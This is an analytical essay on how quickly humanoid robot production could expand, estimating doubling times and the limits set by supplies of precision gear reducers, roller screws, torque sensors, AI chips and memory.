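In Patel's podcast interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, the researcher Carl Shulman also separates the financial return on a robot from the time it takes to reproduce one physically. He asks how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would take to produce an equivalent set. Like Forethought, he expects the cost of factories to rise about tenfold if they have to pay for themselves in one year. But he thinks mass production, better designs and eliminating human labour costs could reduce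 other costs enough to compensate. He estimates a doubling time of less than a year at first, falling later to a few months.

Shulman also expects a large initial jump from converting the car industry. He calculates that if car factories switched to robots and kept their current output by weight, they could make a billion human-sized robots a year, about 16 doublings above the 2025 level. But the calculation is based only on weight, and a car plant cannot make the precision gears a humanoid needs.

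In 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman uses examples from biology to argue that doubling times could be very short. Some cyanobacteria double in 12 hours, and fruit flies can multiply a hundredfold in weeks. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objects that larger and more complex organisms reproduce more slowly, so an economy that has to make computer chips might take years to double. Shulman accepts the trend but attributes much of it to the difficulty of finding food. Farmed chickens with unlimited feed grow larger than wild adults in six weeks. This shows that complicated things can physically grow fast, but it is weak evidence about factories made of steel and concrete.

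### The maximum balanced growth rate

A factory cannot expand using only its own products. A steelworks, for example, needs machines and buildings as well as steel. The sector's growth therefore depends on whether its industries produce goods in the right proportions.

In a hypothetical economy, one industry makes machines and another puts up buildings. To produce $1 million of either product a year, a company needs $1 million of machines and $0.5 million of buildings. Nothing wears out, and nobody consumes anything. If output is split evenly between machines and buildings, the new machines expand capacity by 50% a year, and half of the new buildings stand empty. If two-thirds of output is machines and one-third is buildings, both are fully used and capacity grows by 67% a year.

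No other mix grows faster, so this mix's growth rate is the economy's maximum balanced growth rate, the fastest rate at which all its industries can grow together if they reinvest everything they produce. Economists also call it the von Neumann growth rate, after John von Neumann, the mathematician who worked out how to calculate it.

The calculation extends Leontief's input-output equation, *x* = *Ax* + *y*. With no consumption, all the goods delivered, *y*, go into equipment and buildings. Let *K* be a table of the capital that each industry needs for one unit of yearly output, and let *D* be a table of the capital that wears out. An economy growing at a rate *g* has to add *gKx* of new capital each year, so

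*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gKx*

The maximum balanced growth rate is the highest *g* that any possible mix of industries can sustain.

Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) solves this equation for 398 American industries, with robots and data centres added to replace all human workers. The results depend on how many hours a week factories run.

| Growth rate per year | Current hours | Staffed around the clock | No stops of any kind |
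|---|---|---|---|
| If labour were free | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| With the cost of robots and computing | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| With costlier mining and energy as well | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| With construction delays as well | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| With some output going to consumption | 0.23 | 0.32 | 0.57 |

Binder expects an automated economy to run between the last two columns, since machines would still have to stop for maintenance. That puts the growth rate, including depletion and construction delays, at 0.59 to 0.95 a year, a doubling time of 9 to 14 months.

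Construction delays matter more in a fast-growing economy because materials in an unfinished building produce nothing, while the same materials in working equipment could more than double in two years. The table assumes an average delay of one month for equipment and six months for buildings. In a version of the calculation without the extra mining and energy requirements, raising the delay for buildings from zero to two years lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49.

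The cost of robots and computing matters less at Binder's central estimate, which includes a $30,000 robot. If both cost ten times as much, growth with plants staffed around the clock falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, which is still a doubling time of 18 months. This is a larger effect than Binder suggests in the later essay on the industrial explosion, which describes a tenfold increase in these costs as having no significant effect.

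Consumption slows growth the most. The last row of the table assumes that people consume part of what the economy makes, which raises the doubling time to 2.2 years with plants staffed around the clock, or 1.2 years with no stops. The later essay gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. Binder thinks competition would push reinvestment higher. If two equal countries could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the industrial capacity after two years.

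These are the best-founded estimates for a self-expanding economy because they come from records of what industries buy. However, they apply only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Machinery now makes up 1.1% of American output and would need to make up about 17%, a change Binder expects to take several years.

A young robot sector buys its copper and chips from existing suppliers, so for a while it could double faster than Binder's maximum, as humanoid production does now. Once it uses most of what its suppliers make, it can grow only as fast as they do, unless it finds substitutes. The absorption date depends on the doubling time in the early period, and the demand shocks are at least as good a guide to that doubling time as the balanced growth rate.

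### Ten to twenty years from a prototype

Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, expects a much slower change. In a discussion with Cotra in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, he estimates that going from a working prototype with all the abilities of a human body to 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots would take 10 to 20 years.

Lee bases this on machines that already work. Six years ago he visited a university where small wheeled robots from the company Starship delivered lunches. They seemed ready to spread everywhere, but they still haven't, although the company has grown a great deal. He suspects the remaining problems were reliability, repairs and thin profits. A humanoid whose elbow motor failed every week, for example, would not be worth buying, even if it worked well in between. Waymo's self-driving cars work, but they will still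 need years to replace most taxi drivers because factories and regulatory approval take time.

Lee's estimate implies a doubling time, though he does not state one. Growing from about 16,000 robots to 100 million takes 12.6 doublings, and growing to a billion takes 15.9.

| Robots in use | Doubling time if it takes 10 years | Doubling time if it takes 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 9.5 months | 19 months |
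| 1 billion | 7.5 months | 15 months |

These are close to the doubling times in the faster forecasts. If the count started from a single prototype, they would be shorter, at roughly four to nine months. Lee differs mainly on when the growth would begin. He thinks current humanoids are nowhere near the prototype he has in mind, and his median estimate is that AI able to sustain itself without people is 50 years away. Ajeya Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, thinks such AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years. She believes robots are limited more by their control software than by their bodies. If so, better AI could quickly make existing designs useful.

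Lee's examples also suggest that growth would be uneven. Companies might sell few robots for years while they make them reliable, then expand quickly. If companies spent the first five of 20 years on repairs and redesign, the number of robots would have to double every 14 months to reach 100 million in the remaining 15.

A one-year doubling time is therefore a reasonable central assumption once rapid expansion has begun, with six months and two years as the faster and slower cases. A six-month doubling time would require the current growth trend in humanoid robots to continue as they shift to useful work at a far larger scale. A two-year doubling time fits an economy that consumes a large part of its output, or one where construction is slow.

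### If the growth rate itself rises

All these calculations use a constant doubling time, but robots would probably become cheaper to make as factories produced more of them. Forethought argues that if a robot took half as much effort to make, the sector could grow twice as fast.

Evidence from other industries suggests how soon that might happen. Todd's *How quickly could robots scale up?* notes that the cost of solar power fell by about 20% with every doubling of production, and that estimates for other industries range from 5% to 40%. At 20%, the cost halves after about three doublings. Forethought finds the same number for the economy as a whole, and expects the robot sector to double one to five times before its growth rate doubles.

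Suppose that the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 1.5 years, the next three take nine months and the last three take four and a half months. The twelve doublings take 5.6 years in total, instead of the 12 years they would take at a constant growth rate.

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 12 doublings |
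|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |
| 3 | 4.0 years | 5.6 years |
| 5 | 5.0 years | 8.0 years |
| Constant growth rate | 5.0 years | 12.0 years |

Accelerating growth has little effect on when the robot sector would need the whole world supply of inputs that run short early, unless costs fall unusually fast. It brings that date forward much more for plentiful inputs, because the later doublings take less time, so the dates for different inputs end up closer together.

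The pattern cannot continue indefinitely. With three doublings at each rate, any number of doublings would fit within six years, which would mean infinitely many robots by then. Long before that, some part of the process would stop getting faster. Forethought acknowledges that one type of equipment with a slower learning curve could hold back the rest. Falling costs also do not shorten every delay, since a cheaper factory may take just as long to build.

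### Starting from a different number

The sector's starting size matters much less than its doubling time. If it started ten times larger, at 160,000 humanoids a year, it would reach any given size only 3.3 doublings sooner.

Every count of doublings that starts from 16,000 humanoids would fall by 1.6 if it started instead from Counterpoint Research's forecast of 50,000 for 2026, and by 1.9 if it started from Smart Analytics Global's forecast of nearly 60,000. Liao (2026), in *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026*, reports that Morgan Stanley raised its forecast for China alone from 28,000 to 50,000, an increase of less than one doubling. The highest figure is the 40,000 Chinese shipments in six months that Tao and Zhang report. If that is right and the second half of the year only matches the first, the year's total would be 80,000 and the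 count would fall by 2.3 doublings.

Using the 2026 figure also starts the count a year later. With a one-year doubling time, 1.6 fewer doublings therefore move the calendar date of each shortage only about seven months earlier.

The sector could be much larger by the time robots can do most of the work of building robots. If production reaches the 200,000 robots a year that Denain and Rivière assume for the end of 2027, people will already have completed 3.6 of the doublings.

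## Precision gears, screws and sensors

The gears in a humanoid's joints would probably run short first. Denain and Rivière estimate that current world gear production could supply about 500,000 humanoids a year, five doublings above the number made in 2025. Sensors, screws and motors would run short over the next three doublings or so.

### How a joint works

A reducer with a ratio of 100 to 1 turns the joint at a hundredth of the motor's speed and, after friction losses, with nearly a hundred times its torque, or turning force. A robot's reducers must also have very little backlash, the play between gear teeth. Half a degree of play in a shoulder lets a hand 60 cm away move by 5 mm, which is too much for a robot that has to put a screw into a hole.

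In a planetary reducer, the motor turns a central gear, which drives several other gears around the inside of a toothed ring. The frame that carries these gears turns the joint. Because the gears share the load, the reducer is strong for its size, and robot makers use it in load-bearing joints such as the thighs.

A cycloidal reducer has a disc with a wavy edge inside a ring of pins. The motor turns an off-centre shaft that pushes the disc around the ring. The disc has one fewer wave than the ring has pins, so each turn of the motor rotates it by only one wave. Many waves press against the pins at once, which helps the reducer survive shocks, but it tends to be heavier than the other types.

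A strain wave reducer, also called a harmonic drive, relies on a gear that bends. The motor turns an oval plug inside a thin steel cup, which has teeth on its outside. The plug presses these teeth into a rigid ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, a full turn of the plug moves the cup by two teeth, a ratio of 100 to 1 in a single step. The reducer is light and has almost no backlash, so it suits wrists and fingers. The cup is hard to make because it must flex millions of times without cracking.

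Some robot limbs use screws to push in a straight line. A planetary roller screw has threaded rollers between a threaded shaft and the nut around it. A ball screw has balls instead of rollers and carries less load. A lead screw has neither, so its threads slide against each other and waste more power.

Joint sensors include encoders, which measure the joint's angle, and torque sensors, which measure how far a piece of metal twists under load, and so how hard the limb is pushing. A servo motor uses feedback like this to reach and hold a commanded position.

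### How many humanoids today's output could supply

Denain and Rivière estimate that the world produces about 3 million planetary, 2 million cycloidal and 12 million strain wave reducers a year. Their humanoid has six planetary and four cycloidal reducers, and their ceiling for strain wave reducers implies another 12, for a total of 22. Dividing the output of each type by the number in each robot gives the ceilings below. The last column shows how many times production would have to double from 16,000 humanoids a year to reach each ceiling.

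| Part | Ceiling, humanoids per year | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary reducers | 500,000 | 5.0 |
| Cycloidal reducers | 500,000 | 5.0 |
| Strain wave reducers | 1 million | 6.0 |
| Torque sensors | 1.25 million | 6.3 |
| High-resolution encoders | 1.25 million | 6.3 |
| Planetary roller screws | 1.5 million | 6.6 |
| Ball screws | 2.5 million | 7.3 |
| Lead screws | 2.5 million | 7.3 |
| Motion controllers | 3.75 million | 7.9 |
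| Servo motors | 4.55 million | 8.2 |

Denain and Rivière think the ceilings below the reducers in this table are probably too low, because manufacturers publish little about their output.

The world supply of most other parts could support far more robots. The world makes 31 billion tiny motion and pressure sensors a year, tens of billions of bearings, and batteries that hold a total of 2 billion kilowatt-hours. If a humanoid needed a 2-kilowatt-hour battery, current battery output would be enough for a billion robots a year, which would take 16 doublings to reach.

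Sales figures give an independent check on the reducer ceiling. Mou (2026) reports in *Market Outlook for Precision Gearboxes and Geared Motors* that industrial robots accounted for $878 million of sales in 2025, or 27.3% of the world market, so the whole market was about $3.2 billion. Sales to humanoid makers grew fivefold that year, from $16 million to about $80 million, or 2.5% of the market. At constant prices, their purchases could grow 40-fold, or 5.3 doublings, before they equalled the whole 2025 market. This is close to Denain and Rivière's result, although it leaves out any gears that robot companies make for themselves.

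The ceiling set by cycloidal reducers matters less than it appears to in the table, because a robot company that couldn't buy them could design around them. Mou finds that most humanoids use strain wave and planetary reducers, and that their makers are only testing cycloidal ones for certain waist, hip and knee joints. But even if all three types were interchangeable, the 17 million reducers made each year would be enough for only about 770,000 humanoids, 0.6 doublings above the tightest ceiling.

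The ceiling for strain wave reducers may be too high. 中财网's *人形机器人爆发 谐波减速器国产替代加速* (2026), a summary of a broker's report on a Chinese financial site, puts the 2026 capacity of the Japanese market leader, Harmonic Drive Systems, at 3.47 million a year. 中财网's *人形机器人需求爆发 绿的谐波产能扩张抢占万亿空间* (2026) gives the 2025 capacity of the largest Chinese maker, Leaderdrive, as 640,000. 虎嗅网's *宇树自研减速器，绿的谐波开始准备“Plan B”* (2026) reports that Laifual, another Chinese maker, had capacity for 270,000 in the first half of 2026. Together the three can make about 4.7 million a year, well short of 12 million. Smaller makers supply some of the difference, but if the true total were close to 4.7 million, the ceiling would be under 400,000 humanoids a year and strain wave reducers would run short first.

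Four-legged robots also use planetary reducers. Denain and Rivière's ceiling of 750,000 quadrupeds a year implies that each uses four. The 81,000 quadrupeds made in 2025 would then have needed about 324,000 reducers, more than three times as many as the humanoids needed. If production of both kinds of robot doubled at the same rate, they would need all of today's planetary reducers after 2.8 doublings, instead of five for humanoids alone.

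TrendForce (2025) expected humanoid shipments to exceed 50,000 in 2026. At 50,000 a year, humanoid makers would need a tenth of 2025's planetary and cycloidal reducers, the share at which shortages might begin. So far, however, suppliers of strain wave reducers have mostly had too few customers. Leaderdrive used only 68% of its capacity in 2025. MarketPublishers' *Global Humanoid Robot Harmonic Reducers Market 2026* estimates that humanoid makers bought fewer than 100,000 strain wave reducers that year, about as many as one modern production line can make. That estimate implies that the average humanoid contained at most about six, half as many as Denain and Rivière's robot. In *Humanoid Robotics*, calypsoresearch expects humanoid makers to use about 40% of the world's strain wave capacity even in its most optimistic near-term case, and parts to become the main limit only later.

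### Robots that need more parts

Denain and Rivière's humanoid is a low- to mid-range machine with simple hands. They warn that the number of reducers per robot could triple or more if the industry moves to hands as complex as those of Tesla's Optimus. Tripling would cut the lowest ceiling from 500,000 humanoids a year to about 167,000, and the sector would reach it after 3.4 doublings instead of five.

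It is unclear how many motors those hands contain. Denain and Rivière give roughly 50 actuators, or motor-and-gear units, per hand. McKinsey's *Turning humanoid supply chain constraints into billion-dollar wins* gives 50 for both hands together, plus 28 in the body. If every actuator needed a reducer, McKinsey's count would mean 78 reducers per robot, 3.5 times as many as in the simpler humanoid, and would lower the ceiling by 1.8 doublings. With 50 actuators in each hand, the ceiling would fall by 2.5 doublings. Figure says its supply chain can provide 3 million actuators for 100,000 robots. At 30 actuators each, its robots would lower the ceiling by only 0.4 doublings.

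These totals combine gears of different sizes. Fingers do not need the large planetary reducers that move a thigh, so complex hands would mainly raise demand for very small gears, which existing factories may be unable to make in large numbers. Laifual shipped 239,500 strain wave reducers in the first half of 2026, and 虎嗅网 reports that 10.6% of them, or about 25,000, were 52 mm across or smaller. Even if all of these were small enough for a finger, they would supply only about 500 robots with 50 small joints each. Larger suppliers have started to develop such parts. TrendForce reports that Harmonic Drive showed ultra-compact reducers for humanoids at a Tokyo exhibition in December 2025.

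Many robots may not need complex hands. Denain and Rivière expect much of the early demand to come from warehouses and light manufacturing, where simpler hands are often good enough. They also point out that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has done precise work with simple grippers by improving the software. Robots with grippers would be the obvious choice for a sector trying to grow quickly, wherever they can do the job.

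Wear could matter nearly as much as the design of the hands. Makers quote working lives of around 10,000 hours for strain wave reducers, which a robot working around the clock would reach in 14 months. If robot production doubled every year and each robot got new reducers every 14 months, replacements would add about 80% to demand, and the sector would reach the supply limit almost one doubling sooner. Most of today's humanoids work far fewer hours, so current sales do not show this effect.

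The number of roller screws varies even more between designs. 中财网's *人形机器人加速落地 丝杠国产替代迎来关键窗口期* (2026) gives 10 to 16 planetary roller screws for a general-purpose humanoid. But MarketPublishers' *Global Humanoid Robot Roller Screw Market Growth 2026-2032* estimates that the world made only about 15,700 roller screws for humanoids in 2025, less than one per robot, and had capacity to make about 19,000. If these figures are roughly right, most humanoids had no roller screws and used only rotary joints to move their limbs.

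At 14 screws per robot, a capacity of 19,000 screws a year would supply fewer than 1,400 humanoids, about a thousandth of Denain and Rivière's ceiling. Their ceiling assumes that all the screws now made could go into robots, including those made for other machines, while the smaller figure counts only screws already intended for humanoids. The smaller figure is a poor guide to how many roller screws the industry could make if more robot companies wanted them, but it suggests that factories would have to do a lot of work before they could meet that demand.

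### A billion robots from car factories

Todd compares cars and robots by weight, as Shulman does, and reaches a ceiling about 2,000 times the reducer ceiling, or 11 doublings higher. Carmakers produce about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kg each comes to 135 billion kg. A humanoid weighs about 80 kg, so if factories that switched from cars to robots produced half as much by weight, they could make about 840 million robots a year, which Todd rounds to a billion.

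Todd's figure measures general factory capacity, meaning the buildings, presses, machine tools and workers that could turn metal into robots if they had every part they needed. Denain and Rivière measure how many specialised parts the world makes now. A billion of their humanoids would need 22 billion reducers. The car industry would have to produce about 240 precision reducers for every car it stopped making. The world now makes 17 million of these reducers a year. Todd acknowledges that another input, perhaps a type of sensor, could limit production, and asks readers who know about manufacturing how realistic the conversion is.

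The lower ceiling applies if the sector has to buy its parts from today's suppliers. The higher one roughly indicates how far production could grow before the world needed more general heavy industry. Reaching the higher ceiling would mean converting general capacity into specialised capacity, and some of that conversion looks easy. humanoid.guide (2026) finds that die casting, machining and bearing production carry over from cars to humanoids almost unchanged. Gears are harder, but at least one car supplier has begun to make them for robots.

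Schaeffler, a German company, has made more than 2 million strain wave reducers for cars over the past ten years. The Robot Report's *Schaeffler plans to mass produce gearboxes for humanoid robots in 2027* (2026) describes the company's plan to make them for humanoids. Most manufacturers cut the teeth with precision machine tools, which is slow and needs expensive equipment. Schaeffler presses the metal into shape instead, which cuts the time for some steps from minutes to seconds. It expects this to reduce manufacturing costs by more than 25% and material use by more than 75%. If the pressed gears last as long as machined ones, the supply of precision machine tools would matter much less.

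Assembly is still slow. The head of Schaeffler's Chinese business told a conference that a single robot joint takes dozens of bolts to put together (张 2026, *世界机器人大会上，专家热议*). Another speaker there said robot companies often have to develop parts themselves because no established supplier makes a suitable version.

### How fast the supply of parts could grow

Denain and Rivière expect current expansion plans to at least double reducer output by 2028 and quadruple it by 2030, which would raise the tightest ceiling by one doubling by 2028 and two by 2030. If robots became useful enough to set off a demand shock, they think output could grow 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. That would raise the ceiling by 3.3 to 4.9 doublings. If that growth took three years, output would have to multiply by 2.2 to 3.1 each year, about as fast as American fighter production grew in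 the Second World War.

They argue that production could expand rapidly because reducers are much easier to make than computer chips. Reducer makers work to tolerances of micrometres, not nanometres, and do not need clean rooms. Chinese manufacturers invest heavily and accept low profits, and many are close to the robot companies they supply, so they can change a design quickly.

Reducer production grew quickly in 2026. 王 (2026), in *机器人减速器上市公司持续推进产品研发*, cites official statistics showing that China made 44.4% more robot reducers in the first nine months of the year than in the same period of 2025. At that rate, output doubles in just under two years. Laifual's shipments grew faster, rising 112% in the first half of the year. Its average cost per reducer fell by 27%, from 482 yuan to 351 yuan, and it used 95% of its capacity.

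If robot production doubled every year and the supply of planetary reducers kept growing at 44% a year, demand for them would equal supply after between ten and eleven doublings instead of five. But reducer makers would have to keep growing at that rate for a decade. If robot production kept doubling every six months, as it does now, the same growth in supply would add less than two doublings.

New factories do not seem especially expensive. 王 reports that Fulin, a Chinese parts maker, plans to spend 250 million yuan (under $40 million) on the first phase of a plant designed to make 2 million robot joints a year. At 30 joints per robot, that would be enough for about 67,000 humanoids, four times as many as the world made in 2025. In Changzhou, a new plant for 300,000 planetary and strain wave reducers was due to start production in November, according to 睿思网's *常州南鹏人形机器人用精密减速器项目正式竣工 预计下月投产*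 (2026). The gearbox maker GearKo says it has raised its yearly capacity for the same two types from 400,000 to 1 million.

Leaderdrive has pushed back the completion of a plant from the end of 2026 to the end of 2028. The plant would make another 1 million strain wave reducers a year. 虎嗅网 links the delay to rapid changes in robot design. Leaderdrive's customers want many different sizes and types, and some, such as the robot maker Unitree, are developing their own joints. The company is investing in production lines that can switch between models, because a large factory for one kind of gear could be out of date before it opened.

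An investor whom 王 interviewed advises parts makers to distinguish firm orders from sample requests and mass-production forecasts, and to add capacity in stages. This caution is reasonable for any single company, but it makes the industry slower to prepare for a jump in demand, because suppliers who follow the advice will not build for a tenfold rise until the orders arrive.

If only reducer output grew, the supply of torque sensors and encoders would limit production to 1.25 million humanoids a year, just 1.3 doublings above the original ceiling. Denain and Rivière's range for a demand shock starts at 5 million a year. Making that many would take four times the current world output of torque sensors and encoders and more than three times that of roller screws, for designs that use them. Making 15 million would take 12 times the current output of sensors and encoders and ten times that of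 roller screws.

Roller screws are slow to make because most manufacturers grind the threads. humanoid.guide expects a shortage of thread-grinding capacity to limit production until 2027 or 2028. The threads inside the nut take the longest, and 中财网's *冷成形突破丝杠量产瓶颈 人形机器人降本加速* (2026) reports that the best machines for grinding them are scarce and slow to arrive. Some Chinese companies hope to shape the threads by cold forming (pressing or rolling the metal without heating it) and then grind only the surfaces that need the most accuracy. But most Chinese screw makers are still sending samples to customers for testing and have not yet shown that they can make large numbers of screws of consistent quality.

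The supply of torque sensors may be harder to expand than that of gears or screws. McKinsey rates the supply of motors as a low risk, because carmakers and electronics companies already buy them in huge numbers, and encoders as a medium risk, because makers would have to adapt existing models. It rates strain wave reducers, roller screws, and force and torque sensors as high risks. Only a few companies make six-axis sensors, which measure pushes and twists in every direction. These companies automate little of the work and need specialised equipment to calibrate the sensors. Car factories have few such sensors to divert to robots, so a shortage would last until the makers had built more calibration equipment or robot companies had found a way to do without the sensors.

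## Chips for robots and for the data centres that run them

Chips would probably run short much later than gear reducers. If each robot needs as much computing as Binder assumes, one year's output of AI chips at the 2026 rate could run about 65 million new humanoids. Robot production would have to double 12 times from its 2025 level to reach that ceiling, compared with five times for gear reducers. But nobody knows how much computing a useful robot needs, and plausible estimates put the chip ceiling between five and 19 doublings above the 2025 level.

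### Processors, data centres and memory

A humanoid carries its own computer because a distant server would be too slow for some decisions. For example, a robot that trips has to move its foot within a fraction of a second. Simpler chips in the joints control the motors, and many companies can make those with older equipment.

A larger AI model can run in a data centre and send the robot instructions over a network. This saves the robot's battery and lets many robots share a server. The servers use AI chips, which perform huge numbers of multiplications at once. Both the robot and the data centre also need memory to hold the AI model and the data it is processing.

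AI chips and the most powerful robot processors use leading-edge logic, which means calculating circuits made with the newest manufacturing processes. These fit more transistors into the same area and do more computation per watt. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC depends on machines made only by the Dutch company ASML, which print tiny patterns with extreme ultraviolet light. Older kinds of chip do not need these machines.

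An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, made of stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all of it. TSMC then joins the memory and the processor on a thin, densely wired piece of silicon, a step called advanced packaging.

Memory and packaging have been harder for AI companies to get than logic. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging for their AI chips in 2025, but only about 12% of the world's leading-edge logic. Phones and PCs use much of the remaining logic, so AI companies could get more by outbidding phone makers. They have no similar group of buyers to outbid for high-bandwidth memory.

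According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), the worst shortage moved from packaging to memory during 2025. Epoch AI expects memory to stay in short supply through 2027, and logic to become scarcer as new AI chips switch to the more advanced 3-nanometre process.

The shortage has spread to the ordinary memory that a robot would carry, because the same companies make both kinds. Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* reports that prices of common types of consumer memory rose about fourfold between September and November 2025. According to Epoch AI, demand for AI chips also raised prices for makers of smartphones, cars and games consoles in 2025.

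### World output of AI chips in 2026

Some AI chips are several times as powerful as others, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures output in H100-equivalents rather than in number of chips. The H100, made by Nvidia, was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. A chip that can do 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The operations are multiplications and additions of 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format that AI models commonly use.

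There is no full-year figure for 2026 chip sales yet, but we can estimate one from 2025 sales and the growth rate. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times the total a year earlier. Sales in 2025 were therefore about 13 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, 2026 sales would be about 33 million H100-equivalents.

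Quarterly figures give the same result. The shipments in Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* add up to 4.5 million H100-equivalents for the last quarter of 2025. At the same growth rate, shipments would total 33 million in 2026, including 9 million in the third quarter. Epoch AI puts that quarter's shipments of Google's chips at 2 million, or 22% of the 9 million, which matches Google's share in Voronoi's figures. Most of Epoch AI's estimates for individual chips could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. An error of that size in the total would move the ceiling by 0.6 doublings.

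### How many robots those chips could run

One H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. A thousand trillion operations a second is one PFLOP/s, so an H100 provides about 2 PFLOP/s and the world's 2026 output provides about 65 million PFLOP/s.

Binder assumes that a robot working around the clock needs 1 PFLOP/s and that a server with eight AI chips provides about 30 PFLOP/s. One server can then run about 30 robots. The 2026 output equals about 2.2 million of these servers, which gives the ceiling of 65 million robots a year.

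This ceiling leaves out the chips for training AI models, because training a model takes the same amount of computing however many robots use it. It also leaves out replacements for worn-out chips. AI chips last several years, so a sector that doubled every year would have few old ones to replace.

The cost per robot is less certain than the ceiling. Binder's server costs about $425,000, including its share of the building, cooling, power supply and networking, which comes to $14,000 per robot. He assumes that its eight H100s provide 30 PFLOP/s, which is close to the peak rate Nvidia advertises for calculations where half the numbers are zero and the chip can skip them. On Epoch AI's figure, they provide only 16 PFLOP/s. At that rate, computing costs about $27,000 per robot, almost as much as the $30,000 robot body in Binder's model. The ceiling does not change, because it depends on total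 computing power, not the number of servers.

### If the robot does its own computing

The processors in current humanoids are much less powerful than Binder assumes. Unitree sells a research version of its G1 humanoid with a Jetson Orin, an Nvidia computer for robots that provides about 0.05 PFLOP/s. Nvidia's Jetson Thor, released in 2025, provides about 0.5 PFLOP/s. If each robot needed only as much computing as an Orin provides, the world's AI chips could run 1.3 billion new robots a year, which is 16.3 doublings above 2025 production. If each needed as much as a Thor provides, the chips could run 130 million a year, or 13 doublings.

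However, the G1 does not do a manual worker's job all day. Its processor is enough for walking, demonstrations and research, but that is weak evidence of how much computing a robot would need to repair a machine.

A processor inside the robot would also draw on different supplies from a data-centre chip. Jetson Thor uses ordinary memory and does not need advanced packaging, so its supply depends mainly on leading-edge logic. Factories cut logic chips from silicon wafers 12 inches across. The quarterly figures in Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-component estimates add up to about 3.8 million leading-edge wafers in 2025. If each wafer yielded 100 working robot processors, that would be enough for 380 million humanoids a year, or 14.5 doublings. At 50 per wafer, the limit would be one doubling lower. Older processors such as Orin do not use these wafers.

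Ordinary memory might run short sooner. A Jetson Thor has 128 gigabytes, about as much as ten high-end phones. Making 65 million robots a year with that much memory each would therefore use about the same amount as making 650 million high-end phones, and memory makers already cannot meet demand.

### How much computing a robot needs

Binder's figure of 1 PFLOP/s comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 report *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* One of Carlsmith's methods counts the signals that pass through synapses, the connections between brain cells. The brain has about 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, and each carries 0.1 to 1 signals per second on average. Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 operations to imitate the effect of each signal. Multiplying these figures gives a range of 0.01 to 100 PFLOP/s.

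This range spans a factor of 10,000, or 13.3 doublings. No other input in this comparison is nearly as uncertain. Even the uncertainty in the number of reducers per robot changes the limit set by gear supply by less than three doublings.

| Computing per robot | Ceiling, robots per year | Doublings | Doublings with 10% of supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 PFLOP/s | 6.5 billion | 18.6 | 15.3 |
| 0.1 PFLOP/s | 650 million | 15.3 | 12.0 |
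| 1 PFLOP/s | 65 million | 12.0 | 8.7 |
| 10 PFLOP/s | 6.5 million | 8.7 | 5.4 |
| 100 PFLOP/s | 650,000 | 5.4 | 2.0 |

At 100 PFLOP/s per robot, AI chips would run short at almost the same point as reducers, but a robot that needed so much computing would be too expensive to use. Binder gives a rental price of $2.50 an hour for an H100, or about $1.26 an hour per PFLOP/s. Computing for such a robot would cost $126 an hour, while Binder values the labour it replaces at $30 an hour. At these prices, a robot that needed more than about 24 PFLOP/s would cost more to run than hiring a person, and the sector would hardly grow until computing became cheaper. For a sector that does grow, the ceiling is therefore at least 2.7 million robots a year, or 7.4 doublings, unless computing prices fall a lot.

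The brain may be a poor guide to how much computing a robot needs. Binder treats Carlsmith's estimate as a loose upper limit on what is physically necessary, since a specialised AI system can do many tasks with far less computing than a brain. But engineers may not have found software that efficient by the time robots start to replace workers, and the first useful robots could need much more computing than later ones.

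A more direct estimate would start from the AI model that controls the robot. A neural network performs roughly two operations per parameter (a number it learns in training) for every token (a small piece of data) it processes. A model with 7 billion parameters that processed 1,000 tokens from the robot's cameras and sensors ten times a second would need about 0.14 PFLOP/s. A model with 100 billion parameters would need 2 PFLOP/s. Chips rarely reach their peak speed, so the robot sector would have to buy more capacity than this. Once robots do ordinary jobs reliably, engineers will be able to measure how large the models have to be, and the range will narrow quickly.

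The falling cost of inference (running a trained model) suggests that the requirement could drop fast. Epoch AI found that the cost of a fixed level of language model performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Chips have become only about 30% more cost-effective each year, so most of this fall must have other causes, such as smaller models that do the same work. If a robot's computing needs fell tenfold, the ceiling would rise by 3.3 doublings. But these measurements are for language models, and robot makers might use the savings to run larger models instead of buying fewer chips.

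Counting operations also leaves out how fast data can move between the memory and the processor, which often matters more for running a model. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. If robot control depends on memory speed in the same way, the number of robots that new chips can run may be growing faster than the number of H100-equivalents.

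### Competing with other uses of AI

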